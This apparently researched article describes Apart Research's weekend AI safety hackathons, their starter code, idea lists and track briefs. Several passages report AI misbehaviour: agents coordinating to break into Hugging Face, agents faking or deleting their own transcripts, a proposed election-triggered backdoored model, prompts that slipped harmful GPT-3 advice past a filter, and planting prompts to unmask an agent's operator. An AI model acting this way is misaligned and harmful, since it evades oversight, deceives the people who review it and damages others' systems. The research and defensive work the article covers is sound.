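# Apart Research's starter code and idea lists for AI safety hackathons

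## What Apart's sprints are and why teams receive prepared materials

Apart Research is a nonprofit organisation that works on AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its research staff currently study how these systems might manipulate people. Its largest activity by headcount is the sprint, a weekend research hackathon open to anyone. Small teams choose a question, investigate it and hand in a short report on Sunday night. Esben Kran founded Apart and started the sprints in 2022 as Alignment Jams. Kran has since moved to the board, and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey now runs the organisation.

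At an ordinary hackathon, programmers build a product over a day or two. Apart adapted the format for research and added prepared materials. Starter code is a working program or a Colab notebook (which opens in a browser and runs on Google's computers) that a team alters to run its own experiment. An idea list contains suggested research questions. Depending on the event, teams may also get reading guides, recorded talks, data sources and a report template.

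### One sprint, from sign-up to feedback

Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for 6 to 8 November, is a fair example of the current format. It focuses on failures that arise among several AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) rather than within a single agent. An incident in July 2026 prompted the event. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used a shared directory as a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

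To sign up, people filled in a form with their name, location and professional profiles. Apart also invited them to state their experience of AI safety ("No prior experience" was one of the four options) and to sketch a project they might like to try. Apart split the theme into four tracks, each with its own brief: test environments that keep agents contained, how groups of agents organise, sturdier infrastructure for agents, and oversight of whole groups.

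A sprint opens with talks. At the first language model event in 2022, the organisers went through the starter code, and the researcher Ian McKenzie spoke about inverse scaling, the finding that larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain tasks. The Cape Town hub for AI Safety South Africa's *Digital Minds Research Sprint* began with pizza at six on Friday evening so that people could find collaborators. Participants don't need to bring a team, and in the October event listed in allai.events' *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026), teams could have one to five members. Kran has tried several ways of forming teams of strangers and thinks the best is to have people share ideas online before the weekend and form teams around those. Matching people by background worked less well.

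Teams then work for roughly two days. Apart usually says 48 hours, though the first event lasted 44 and the 2026 sprints run a little longer because submissions close at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", which is when Sunday ends in the last time zone to reach midnight. Each team uploads a PDF report with a title and a short summary. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional.

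Judges score the reports and write comments on them. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging at a September sprint on responding to AI incidents, where the organisers suggested spending twenty to thirty minutes on each report, including comments. Apart aims to send written feedback to every team, but this depends on volunteers such as Schipper filing their reviews. The best teams share cash prizes, and some are invited to continue their work. The November event offered $4,000, with a further $4,000 for those who took part in person in Los Angeles.

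### After the weekend

*How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, written for Apart in November 2025 (JaimeRV, 2025), described three stages, each harder to enter than the last. A sprint lasted 48 hours. Promising teams then spent four to six weeks in a programme called the Studio, and the best of those spent four to six months in the Apart Fellowship, working towards a publication.

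Apart deliberately narrows the number of participants so it can concentrate its help on the most promising people and projects. It considers it normal for a team to stop after the weekend, since the members leave with some experience and a report. Costs help explain this approach. JaimeRV estimates that an additional sprint for 300 or more people costs about $12,500, or about $40 per person, compared with about $1,000 per person in the Studio and $5,000 per fellow.

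Apart added the Studio in late 2024. Before that, teams went straight from a sprint to the Fellowship. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart's guide for admitted teams, described about two weeks of turning the sprint report into something fit to share, after which a team could spend about four more weeks on a research proposal. According to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart's fellowship page as of May 2026, Apart usually invited the top 5 to 20 per cent of projects to the Studio, and about 40 per cent of Studio participants advanced to the Fellowship. Ignoring differences in team size, those rates mean that between 2 and 8 per cent of sprint projects reached the Fellowship.

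Apart seems to have since dropped the Studio as a separate programme. By October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page listed only Sprints and Fellowships as programmes. In the announcement for the December sprint, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), selected teams continue through the Fellowship, with no stage in between. It is unclear whether Apart closed the Studio or merged it into the Fellowship.

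### Growth since 2022

The first language model event was small, with 29 sign-ups, 15 participants and seven projects, according to *Results from the language model hackathon* (Kran, 2022). One team found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, became less truthful when it was also instructed to be friendly.

Outside funding helped Apart Research run more hackathons. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four of the early events. Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a 2023 proposal on the funding website Manifund, sought $50,000 to run five more. Around the turn of 2023–24, Apart Research returned to Manifund with a plan to attract 1,000 new participants within six months. In its mid-2025 appeal, Apart Research (2025) warned that its funding would run out that June and asked for $954,800 to cover a year with eight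 full-time staff. It survived, with about four staff in November. Kamil, who runs operations at Apart, announced a sprint for April 2026.

| Date | Sprints to date | Participants | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 1 | 15 | 7 | Kran |
| 2023 | 13 | over 900 | 168 | Apart Research |
| Turn of 2023–24 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | Apart Research |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | over 3,500 | not given | Apart Research |
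| November 2025 | 45 | over 5,000 | 485 | JaimeRV |
| April 2026 | over 55 | over 7,000 | not given | Kamil |
| October 2026 | over 50 | over 8,700 | over 1,700 | Apart Research |

These numbers all come from Apart, and they are not fully consistent. The later totals start in November 2022, so they may leave out the language model event held that autumn before the November sprint. The apparent fall in the number of sprints during 2026 is probably due to rounding.

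The rise in projects is harder to judge. Apart would have had to collect some 1,200 reports in eleven months, after 485 in the previous three years. Part of the explanation is that JaimeRV published the lower figure during a sprint with more than 1,000 participants, and that figure presumably excludes their reports. Individual events have also become much bigger, though their size varies a lot. Schipper reports 234 entries for the September 2026 sprint, while Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, report 70 projects for a January sprint that drew over 500 people. A change in what Apart counts as a project could account for some of the rise.

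"Participant" is also ambiguous. About half of those who signed up in 2022 took part. AI Safety México, which ran two hubs for a sprint in June 2026, registered 106 people, of whom 65 attended and produced 19 projects. In September, 971 people signed up for the sprint that produced the 234 entries. If Apart's totals include people who registered but didn't attend, far fewer than 8,700 people did any research.

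### Why a weekend

Apart argues for short events partly because longer ones exclude some people. In 2022 it said that newcomers entered AI safety research mainly through a part-time course ending in a small project or a full-time, paid programme of about three months, which usually meant moving to London or Berkeley. Apart thought the field lacked a third route that was open to all, took little time and could grow to take large numbers. It wanted to reach people who couldn't join the full-time programmes because of a visa, a job, family or lack of money, as well as those the programmes had turned down. It also hoped to attract more senior people than the courses did.

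Apart made this argument when it opened AI Safety Ideas, its website for collecting research ideas, but it applies at least as well to a sprint, which takes a single weekend. The argument was Apart's own judgement of the field, and Apart meant to fill the gap it described. It gave no estimate of how many people were stuck in that gap. Later figures give the argument some support. Apart's fellowship page put the median participant's professional experience at 4.3 years and the share of working professionals at 74 per cent. But those figures describe people in its longer programmes, and sprint participants can be quite different. At the Mexican hubs, most were students or early in their careers.

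Kran has two objections to running events longer than a weekend. People with jobs stay away because they expect the prizes to go to rivals who can also work on weekdays. And people given three weeks tend to put in less time than people given two days, though Kran allows that the size of the prize may change this. Kran also thinks one day is never enough for an original project. Apart has tried a few one-day events and found them good for brainstorming but not much else.

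Kran presents these claims as an organiser's impressions. Another organiser, who had worked with Apart on a campus hackathon, reported that the advice matched their own experience, which gives it some support. But neither offers figures on hours worked or on who stays away, and the claim about three weeks in particular would be fairly easy to test.

### What the materials are for

The sprints' short length makes them easier to join but leaves teams very little time. At the Cape Town hub, working hours were ten to six on Saturday and Sunday, a total of sixteen hours including lunch. A team that kept to those hours and took three of them to install software would have used nearly a fifth of its time before running anything. Teams also need time to choose a research question, which is hard for newcomers to do quickly because they do not yet know what others have tried or what is feasible in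 two days.

Apart prepares materials to help with this. Working code lets a team start by changing an experiment instead of building one, and a list of questions saves it from having to search for a topic. After the 2022 event, Kran recommended starter code and templates to other organisers and planned to provide more of them. By October 2026 the materials addressed more obstacles. According to allai.events, each research question for the sprint on collusion between AI agents came with starter code, a project small enough for a weekend, a rough cost estimate and a version that would run on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. Apart also tries to publish resources and ideas ahead of time, so that people can settle on a topic and a team before the sprint starts.

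Local hosts save work too. Renan Araujo ran an AI governance event for about 30 people in April 2023 as part of a programme for Brazilian students. In a comment on the 2023 Apart Research proposal, he wrote that finding good questions, speakers and mentors, which Apart supplied, would have been too much for the programme alone. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of the hackathons in London, valued being able to offer technical content without heavy mentoring. Both were supporting a funding request, and Araujo gave money to it, so they were not neutral. But the saving they describe is specific, and it helps explain how an organisation with a handful of staff can run events in many cities at once.

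Prepared materials plausibly help teams, though the benefit has not been measured. But teams may also need help that working code does not provide. AI Safety México held a three-hour rehearsal on the opening day and found that many participants expected to build a product, so mentors had to steer them towards research questions.

The second is Kran's own. Teams often reach Sunday morning with no working code and no settled idea, yet some of them win the top prize. Kran attributes this to the ideas they have already tried in code and dropped. If that is right, looking for a question is already partly research, and a list of ready-made questions saves a team less than the simple arithmetic suggests. Hours spent on a broken installation have no such value, so the case for starter code is stronger than the case for idea lists.

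## How the starter code works

In advice to other organisers, Kran described ideal starter code as either a repository (a folder of code shared online) that a participant can copy and run with two typed commands, or a Colab notebook that they can work through from top to bottom. Either should lead to a project worth submitting, with only small changes needed to make it original.

Kran says Apart rarely if ever sees teams stop there and submit the template, and that teams instead copy pieces of the code into strong projects of their own. Kran is an organiser whose own team made the kits, and gives no count to support this observation. For events where teams shared their code, it would be easy to check by comparing their submissions with what Apart gave them.

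### The interpretability kit, 2022–23

Apart built one of its first large kits for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out what algorithms it runs. The kit's repository, interpretability-starter, dates from 31 October 2022, according to the repository-tracking site RepositoryStats. That was eleven days before Apart's first interpretability sprint began. Kran recalls that the materials for these early events included videos and Colab notebooks, and that Neel Nanda, the researcher behind the TransformerLens software library, helped make them. In May 2026 Apart Research still had the repository pinned to the top of its GitHub page, and 77 users had starred it.

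Nanda also wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for one of these events. It gave participants four steps: watch an hour-long video about transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), skim the TransformerLens demo, copy it to a Colab notebook with a free GPU, and pick a problem from Nanda's list of 200. Nanda was firm that they should not get involved in technical set-up.

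Nanda was more relaxed about theory. He recommended building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, using a 1.5-hour tutorial and an exercise that takes two to eight hours. With the video, the total is 4.5 to 10.5 hours, or up to about two thirds of the sixteen working hours at the Cape Town hub. Nanda therefore called the exercise inessential and suggested that people choose a problem first and look things up when they got stuck.

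People who could barely code could also take part by using Nanda's website Neuroscope, which showed the texts that most strongly activated a given neuron in a language model. Participants could look for a pattern in those texts, guess what the neuron responded to, and type in new text to test the guess. They needed to know almost nothing about TransformerLens or transformers.

### One experiment, step by step

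A good example of what the code does comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, keeps track of names. The notes to *Easy-Transformer*, the paper's code, recommend a TransformerLens demo that goes through several of its experiments. Take the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". A team could investigate how the model gets there as follows:

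1. The team opens a notebook, switches on the GPU, installs TransformerLens with one line of code and loads GPT-2 small with another. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the parts that move information from earlier words to later ones.
2. It runs the sentence through the model, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A higher score makes that word more likely to come next.
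3. It subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" to get the logit difference, *d*. The model considers "Mary" *e*^*d* times as likely as "John", so a difference of 3 means about 20 times as likely and a difference of 0 means no preference.
4. It disables one attention head. TransformerLens lets a team attach its own function, called a hook, at almost any point inside the model. Here the hook replaces the head's output with zeros. Researchers call this ablation.
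5. It runs the sentence again. If the logit difference has fallen from 3 to 1 (numbers chosen for illustration), "Mary" is now only 2.7 times as likely as "John", which suggests that the head was helping. A short loop repeats the test for all 144 heads.

The result can be hard to interpret because a head may never output all zeros in normal use, so some of the drop may come from later layers receiving input unlike anything in their training. In *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a tutorial from January 2023, StefanHex warned that ablation can "produce weird results" and preferred a method called patching. The *Alignment Jam* page (2023) on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, lists the tutorial among the posts that came out of Apart's hackathons.

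To patch a model, a team runs it on two nearly identical texts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. StefanHex's first text introduced someone called Alex Hart and ended with "Alex", so the model predicted "Hart". The second used the surname Carroll. StefanHex copied the model's state at the surname, partway through the Carroll run, into the Hart run. The prediction changed to "Carroll", so this part of the model was carrying the surname at that point. Patching has the advantage of using replacement values that the model really produces.

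A small drop in the logit difference can also mislead. Earlier work found that when researchers disable all the heads that do a particular job, other heads, known as backup heads, take over. This can make a disabled head look less important than it was. But if setting heads' outputs to zero can produce odd behaviour, the backup effect might result from how researchers disabled the heads.

At the November 2022 sprint, Lucas Jun Koba Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil tested this by varying the method of replacing a head's output. In code, that can mean changing only the line that supplies the replacement values. Common choices are zeros, the head's average output over many sentences, or its output on a different sentence. The team found similar backup behaviour across the methods it tried. It also found "backup backup heads", a further layer of substitutes.

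It is unclear whether this team started from the supplied notebook, so its project can't be credited to the kit. But the project shows how a small change to a standard experiment can produce a new question. A later paper, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found the effect in several families and sizes of model, using ordinary text rather than specially chosen sentences. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting, so a team that tested a single sentence would have learned little about the effect's strength.

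According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, users can run the same analysis code on another model by changing the model's name, though this flexibility makes the library's own code harder to read. A team could test whether a finding about GPT-2 small also holds in other models, a type of project that Nanda's guide suggested.

Another entry has a clearer link to Nanda's materials. In *Learning Mechanistic Interpretability on Transformers with EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens)*, Muhia describes rewriting Nanda's demo notebook to learn the library, then using its tools to study induction heads (which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen) in a different model. The November 2022 submissions include a project on the same heads in the same model, and Muhia tagged the repository "interpretability-jam". This is close to the use Kran had in mind, though it is only one case.

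### The evaluations kit, 2024

Apart's later kit was for model evaluation, the systematic testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The *AI Model Evaluations Quickstart Guide*, the front page of the evaluations-starter repository, combined short notebooks with a reading list. It was broader than the interpretability kit and more of a collection of separate tools.

A team first needed a model to test. One notebook used TransformerLens to load open models into Colab. Another ran newer ones such as Llama 3 through Replicate, a service that hosts models on its own computers. A third notebook covered fine-tuning, in which a team trains an existing model further on examples it chooses. A team could use this to study, for instance, how easily someone could train a model to behave harmfully.

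For testing, the kit pointed teams to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program with more than 200 ready-made tasks. The harness runs a task's questions through a model and scores the answers, so teams can compare models on the same task. It takes one line to install. Teams could also add their own tasks, which is where an original project would usually begin.

The kit included a notebook for extrapolating trends and another for cloning one's own voice. These suited a May 2024 hackathon on AI and democracy, whose suggested projects included a language model with hidden behaviour that switches on at election time. In Apart Research's announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the organisers acknowledged that sharing projects irresponsibly could be risky and said their disclosure policy would apply.

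### The report template

Teams submit a report as well as code, and Kran considers the report template as worth preparing as the starter code. The template alone should contain everything a team needs to know to submit a great project, since teams spend most of their time in that document. The organiser who worked with Apart on a campus hackathon also singled out starter materials and clear submission requirements as the things to prepare early.

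Kran thinks teams use the judging criteria to decide what to work on, so the criteria belong with the template. Apart usually scores projects on some version of progress on the event's topic, value for AI safety, and quality, including whether others could reproduce the work. At a hackathon on the security of AI agents, judges were asked whether the code was available for review and whether the results were likely to hold beyond the cases tested. A team that reads those questions on Friday has a reason to test more than one sentence or one model.

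Code is optional in the 2026 submissions, so a judge may be unable to run the experiment or see how much of it came from a template.

### What the 2026 sprints supply

Apart still promises starter code for some events. The collusion sprint in October had code for each research question. *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, the announcement for the Montréal edition of a sprint in January, offered "resources, mentors, and starter templates". Recent sprints have also provided things that a team could not easily make in a weekend, especially data.

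For the Swarm Alignment Hackathon in November, Apart Research set up a Resources tab on the event page and, in the overview, pointed teams to three public data sources. The first was Swarm Traces, a reconstruction of the attacks on Hugging Face. The second was a set of logs from the research organisation Transluce showing what AI agents do on the web. The third came from the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share chat rooms and pursue common goals.

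AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* shows how much work this can save. It covers 31 agents, five chat rooms and about 45 successive group goals, and includes a screenshot for every step in which an agent used a computer. A team can load any of its tables with a couple of lines of code. But users have to request access, so a team that first looked at the dataset on Friday night might have had to wait.

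Real data also has problems that a tidy example notebook doesn't. The Swarm Traces investigators found that the roughly 1,200 agents had used 7,905 names because they kept changing them. A team that treated each name as a separate agent would have overestimated the size of the group more than sixfold. The records may also have gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked or deleted roughly 7 per cent of their transcripts.

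For the sprint planned for 11 to 13 December, on telling whether a human is steering an AI agent, Apart Research is offering every participant $500 in credits on a platform for training custom models. It doesn't prescribe methods, but it suggests some starting points, such as timing. An agent acting alone may act on a regular schedule, while one under human direction tends to act shortly after a message arrives. Teams on one track will simulate agents with a known degree of human control. That would give other teams correct answers to test their methods against, which records of real incidents often lack.

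### How kits age

The interpretability kit started going out of date almost immediately. Nanda's talk at the November 2022 sprint used a library called EasyTransformer, which had been renamed TransformerLens by late January 2023. Changes made since the renaming can break older code. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a version of the demo that Nanda told teams to copy, includes instructions for installing the old library. According to StefanHex's tutorial, a free Colab account would be enough, but a reader later had to rework the notebook because it ran out of memory on one.

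Starter code needs regular maintenance, and Apart seems to have stopped providing it. In spring 2025 RepositoryStats counted 17 updates to interpretability-starter, the last about a year earlier. The evaluations kit's front page is also out of date. It presents Llama 3 as one of the latest open models and SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, as the latest academic benchmark of its kind, which were reasonable descriptions in 2024. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, an independent list of notebooks that readers could copy, run and alter, was more explicit about this problem. Its author expected it to stay current only until about late 2024.

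Old code can still be useful for learning. GPT-2 small hasn't changed since 2019, and the experiment with Mary and John still works once the software runs. The more serious problem is that a team may spend its weekend on a question or benchmark that researchers have already abandoned, and the notebook contains no warning about this.

### What a working notebook doesn't teach

An up-to-date notebook can still use a method that doesn't suit a team's question. For example, the trend notebook in the evaluations kit fits a polynomial, a type of curve, to past data and extends it. If a model's score on a test rises from 20 to 40 to 70 per cent over three years, a quadratic curve passes through all three points and predicts an impossible 110 per cent for the fourth year, even though the code has worked as intended.

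This mistake is obvious, but mistakes are often harder to spot. Nanda warned that very small artificial models easily yield interesting findings that have no relevance to real models, and that doing a good project on such small models takes much more skill than starting one. In evaluation, the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, so a team that uses only one wording may end up measuring the effect of that wording.

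Apart tried to address this in the evaluations kit's reading list, which covered the effects of wording and question format and included work on whether typical experiments are large enough to detect the differences they test for. But a beginner with sixteen hours is much more likely to run the notebook than to read a dozen papers. Mentors can help, as can a template with a question about what else might explain the result.

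### Starter code and coding agents

Much of the original case for starter code was that it saved teams set-up work, a lot of which AI coding agents can now do. Anderson (2026), in *4 tips for your next hackathon*, a newsletter from the software company Depot, writes that hackathon projects can now be almost ready for real use when teams present them. Some organisers expect participants to use agents. According to CodeZine's *OpenAI主催「夏のCodex開発祭2026」参加レポート* (2026), a quarter of the judging at an OpenAI student hackathon in Yokohama in September was based on effective use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

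These events were for building products. One source is a software company, and the other describes a hackathon run by the agent's maker. No figures seem to exist on how much time coding agents save at Apart's sprints, or on whether teams with agents still open the starter code.

Organisers still make starter kits. AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a Stanford contest in which entrants write code to predict which test questions an AI system will get right, released one in September 2026. Entries have to run on the organisers' platform, so entrants need to know exactly what format it accepts, however good they or their agents are at programming.

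Something similar is probably true of Apart's kits. An agent can install a library or write a loop over 144 attention heads, but it can't give a team access to a restricted dataset or pay for computing. A tested notebook also gives the team a known result to reproduce before changing anything. This helps the team check code that an agent wrote and no member fully understands.

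## How the idea lists work

Starter code doesn't much help a team that has no research question. In 2022, Apart tried to supply questions through AI Safety Ideas, a website where anyone could browse and add research projects. By 2026, Apart relied mostly on track briefs, which describe a problem and leave each team to come up with its own question about it.

### AI Safety Ideas

Apart opened the site to the public in autumn 2022, after about four months of on-and-off development. It was an early (alpha) version with many features missing. Apart collected ideas from public sources, such as posts on the Alignment Forum (a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work), and users could add their own. Authors could ask Apart to remove or reword their ideas.

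Apart wanted the site to become a place for testing ideas as well as listing them. Its launch post, *AI Safety Ideas* (2022), set out a timetable:

- **November:** users could link hypotheses to ideas and add positive or negative results.
- **December:** better comments, and a way to contact people interested in the same idea or to mentor them.
- **January:** moderators, bounties for work on particular hypotheses, and a simple reputation score for users.
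- **February:** special pages of selected ideas, for events such as Apart's hackathons.
- **March onwards:** permanent identifiers for reviewed results, a more elaborate reputation score, and research on which agendas were making progress.

For example, a user might list the idea of making a language model's uncertainty visible. Another user might add the hypothesis that a particular pattern of internal activity appears whenever the model is unsure. If one team found the pattern in a small model and another failed to find it in a larger one, both results would stay attached to the idea. A funder could then offer a bounty for a third test. Apart hoped this would let funders pay for specific results and let anyone judge how a line of research was progressing.

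It is unclear how much of this Apart built. A page of ideas for one sprint existed by November 2022, three months ahead of schedule, though staff may have put it together by hand. There is no clear sign that the hypothesis tests, bounties or reputation scores went live, and Apart doesn't seem to have published figures on users, ideas or completed projects.

The site's present status is also uncertain. *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, an undated listing for people who want to enter the field, describes it as a working tool. In December 2026, however, the menu on Apart Research's website listed sprints, fellowships and "grand challenges" (research programmes on hard open problems) but not AI Safety Ideas. The site may still be online, but Apart no longer presents it as one of its main programmes.

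### The risks Apart saw

At the launch Apart named four risks and proposed safeguards, several of which it had yet to put in place.

| Risk | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| People work on others' agendas instead of developing their own view | Give no agenda special attention, reward work on new or updated projects, and study how people use the site |
| Few people use the site | Interview users regularly, make feedback easy and try out features on a small group first |
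| Users who don't understand the dangers find ideas that make AI more capable, and fail to handle them carefully | Restrict the site to AI safety themes and encourage users to think about safety |
| Projects that mainly advance AI capabilities take over the bounties and mislead newcomers | Vet ideas and users, state the site's purpose clearly, and let trusted moderators hide doubtful ideas until someone has reviewed them |

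Apart's plan for dealing with low use looks weak. Apart had already interviewed 18 people, and interviews can reveal why users dislike a feature, but they don't bring in people who have never heard of the site. Apart also planned to choose moderators by their scores on the Alignment Forum, where readers vote on posts and comments. A high score probably reflects agreement with established views as well as good judgement, so choosing moderators by score is an awkward way to protect people who want to develop their own views.

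### A list for one weekend

Apart used the site at its interpretability sprint in November 2022. The event page linked to a list of ideas made for that weekend. The announcement, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, highlighted three of the site's ideas: reconstructing a model's input from its internal activity, measuring what a model loses by being interpretable, and making a model's uncertainty interpretable. It also suggested projects from outside the site, such as summarising existing research or studying how well people understand why a language model produced a given output.

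Apart's instructions told teams to work on ideas they came up with during the event and to treat the list as inspiration. As worded in the announcement, the ideas gave a direction but didn't specify a model, a measurement or the time needed, so a newcomer would have had trouble telling which ones could be finished in a weekend.

### Nanda's 200 problems

The list that Nanda's guide recommended, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, dealt with this by grading each problem, though Nanda called the grades and time estimates very rough guesses. The list covers nine areas. For each, it explains why the area matters, gives research advice and suggests reading.

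| Grade | Nanda's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners; a few days to two weeks after some training | How does a small model sort a list of fixed length? |
| B | Possible for beginners, but at least several weeks | How does a model continue "Monday, Tuesday"? |
| C | Harder or vaguer; perhaps a two- to three-month internship | How does a model memorise phone numbers? |
| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea | Why can a model get worse and then better again as it grows? |

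Even grade A problems barely fit in a sprint. Participants in Apart's first hackathon worked an average of 17 hours each, or about two working days. A team of four would put in 68 hours, or eight and a half working days. That is well within Nanda's range, but the comparison holds only if the members can divide the work cleanly and already have the training.

In the guide for Apart's participants, Nanda expected teams to make progress on any grade A problem and perhaps on a B. Nanda thought teams had the best chance of a satisfying finish if they trained a small model on a simple task, such as sorting, because they would know exactly what the model was trained to do, but told teams studying small language models not to expect to finish. Nanda also warned against getting stuck choosing among the 200 options and urged anyone already excited about another question to pursue that instead.

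Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* records some of what people did with the list. Anyone could ask to add finished work or put their name to a problem. By spring 2025, five of the seven beginner problems on simple tasks had work attached, but none of the 23 problems on very small language models did. Most of those 23 were grade B or harder. People may have finished work without recording it, but the pattern suggests that Nanda's grades were a fair guide to what newcomers could complete.

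The spreadsheet also lists an Apart hackathon project as preliminary work on how models continue sequences, beside a later research paper on a related question. Nanda had rated that problem B and commented that partial progress on such problems should be much easier than a full answer. The guide led teams to expect roughly this result, a weekend project that makes a start on a longer problem. The spreadsheet did much of what Apart had planned for AI Safety Ideas, since it connected problems to results and to people who wanted to work on them, without new software.

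Like the notebooks, the list quickly became outdated. In July 2024 Nanda stopped recommending it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it didn't cover sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. It published a new list of ideas that its own interpretability team had no time to pursue.

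Many such lists now exist. *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety* includes one with more than 100 projects on model evaluation and another with 78 on AI governance. It generally leaves out anything from before 2024. But its author was still asking for help estimating how long the projects would take and how hard they were, which is what a weekend team most needs to know.

### Track briefs

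A brief written for a single event has less time to go out of date. The Agent Attribution Hackathon in December 2026 starts from the open question of who, if anyone, is steering an AI agent that turns up in an incident. If a human is operating the agent, responders can contact that person or take legal action, but an agent acting alone calls for a different response. The two cases can look the same from outside. In a 2026 incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute, the person who caught an attack by an agent assumed that a malicious human was directing it closely, when a government body was actually supervising it loosely.

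Apart Research divides the question into three tracks. "Collect" is for finding real agent activity, "Simulate" is for creating activity where the team knows who is in control, and "Attribute" is for distinguishing the cases. Teams choose a main track but may work across them. Apart suggests looking at the timing of an agent's actions, planting prompts that might get an agent to reveal its operator, or having companies vouch for their agents with a digital signature. It also explains that AI-text detectors won't help, because an AI wrote the text in every case.

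According to the brief, judges will favour methods that catch warning signs before any harm occurs and that should still work on next year's agents. Apart reasons that even a very capable rogue agent will need computing power, money and accounts, so it makes sense to monitor those for signs of one.

A problem from Nanda's list settles much more in advance. One grade A problem is to find out whether the mechanism that GPT-2 small uses to keep track of names also appears in a set of models from Stanford. The models, the behaviour and the method are fixed, and Nanda expected that a team could copy nearly all the code. The team still has to run the experiment and interpret the result. A team on the "Attribute" track knows whom its work should help and what the judges value, but it must come up with a question, find data, choose a method and decide what would count as success. One reasonable question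 for a weekend would be whether response times alone can separate the two kinds of agent in simulated records.

Newcomers will probably find a separate, well-defined problem easier, while a brief gives experienced people more room. Apart can combine the two, as it did with the weekend-sized projects for the October collusion sprint. Advice on what not to attempt also helps. For example, *Ideas for AI x Bio hackathon projects* advises against building a complete customer identity-checking tool during a hackathon.

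Briefs also help the organisers learn about the field. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues argue that when many teams work independently on the same broad problem, their results give some insight into which problems are easier to make progress on and where the field has blind spots. A list of 200 separate problems spreads teams too thinly for that. But the argument depends on teams working independently, and they may not if most start from the same few suggestions.

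Briefs also don't remove Apart's old worry about people working on others' agendas. At the April 2026 sprint on AI and biosecurity, each of the four tracks had a sponsor that also supplied mentors and judges. The sponsors presumably know their subjects, but a team that wanted to do well had a reason to work on what its track's sponsor cared about.

### Forming teams around ideas

Teams can also form around an idea. Apart encourages people to share ideas online, and has held sessions that begin with fun facts about the participants and move on to specific research ideas. Kran gives no figures showing that this works better than matching people by background, and doesn't explain why it would.

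A likely reason is that a team formed around an idea has already made its hardest decision, which is what to work on. A programmer, a statistician and a policy student may have complementary skills but still spend Saturday morning looking for a topic they all like. The drawback of forming a team around an idea is that its members may all lack the skills to carry it out. Idea lists probably help most when people arrive without an idea, because they give strangers something specific to discuss.

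### Whether supplied ideas narrow the work

In 2022, a newcomer to the field commented on the launch post that the ideas on the site seemed to follow a single framework, concerned mainly with very general and powerful AI, even though Apart had described AI safety as a field without an agreed framework. The commenter worried that this would put off people with different ideas, and mentioned two neglected topics, narrow AI systems that become dangerous much earlier and conflicts between groups of people who use AI.

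Kran agreed that the site was biased towards existing views and expected this to last for its first few months. Kran also accepted that the listed ideas left out a large literature on the same topics from outside AI safety. This shows that the list was narrow, but not that it limited what people did.

The November 2022 sprint gives a little evidence of how teams used the list. Its 24 entries included projects on backup heads, on induction heads and on making the structures inside neural networks searchable. None of these matches the three ideas in the announcement, so teams didn't just choose from those three, though they may have found their topics elsewhere on the list. The software may have influenced them more than the list did, since a library that makes attention heads easy to examine also makes questions about them more attractive.

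Apart could test this fairly easily by comparing the project ideas on its sign-up forms with the final reports. If projects regularly moved from varied first ideas towards the suggested approaches, the materials would be a likely cause. The comparison would miss any effect on people who had read the suggestions before signing up. Some narrowing would also be welcome, since many first ideas are too big for a weekend.

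### Ideas that could cause harm

Some ideas are dual-use, meaning the same work could help an attacker as well as a defender. In 2022 Apart planned to deal with risky ideas mainly by letting moderators hide them after someone posted them. The organisers of the 2026 biosecurity sprint acted earlier, rejecting proposed tracks that would have had teams probe biosafety measures directly for weaknesses. They also included a session on how to disclose findings responsibly.

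According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, the plan was also for reviewers to check each submission for hazardous information before Apart published it, and for Apart to withhold code or data that could make misuse easier.

The later checks matter because choosing the tracks doesn't fully control what teams do. CyberBio26 (2026), the workshop where the winners presented their work, reports more than 85 submissions. One of the three winning projects was about AI-designed proteins that get past biosecurity screening, along with a defence against them.

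## What the teams produce and how good it is

A typical sprint report describes one small experiment. At the first language model event in 2022, for example, one team wrote 123 prompts meant to get harmful advice from GPT-3. The team rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, but OpenAI's warning system flagged only 22 of the 123. The result is striking for a weekend's work, but the team had no system for choosing its prompts, so the rates may not hold for harmful requests in general.

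### How judges score the reports

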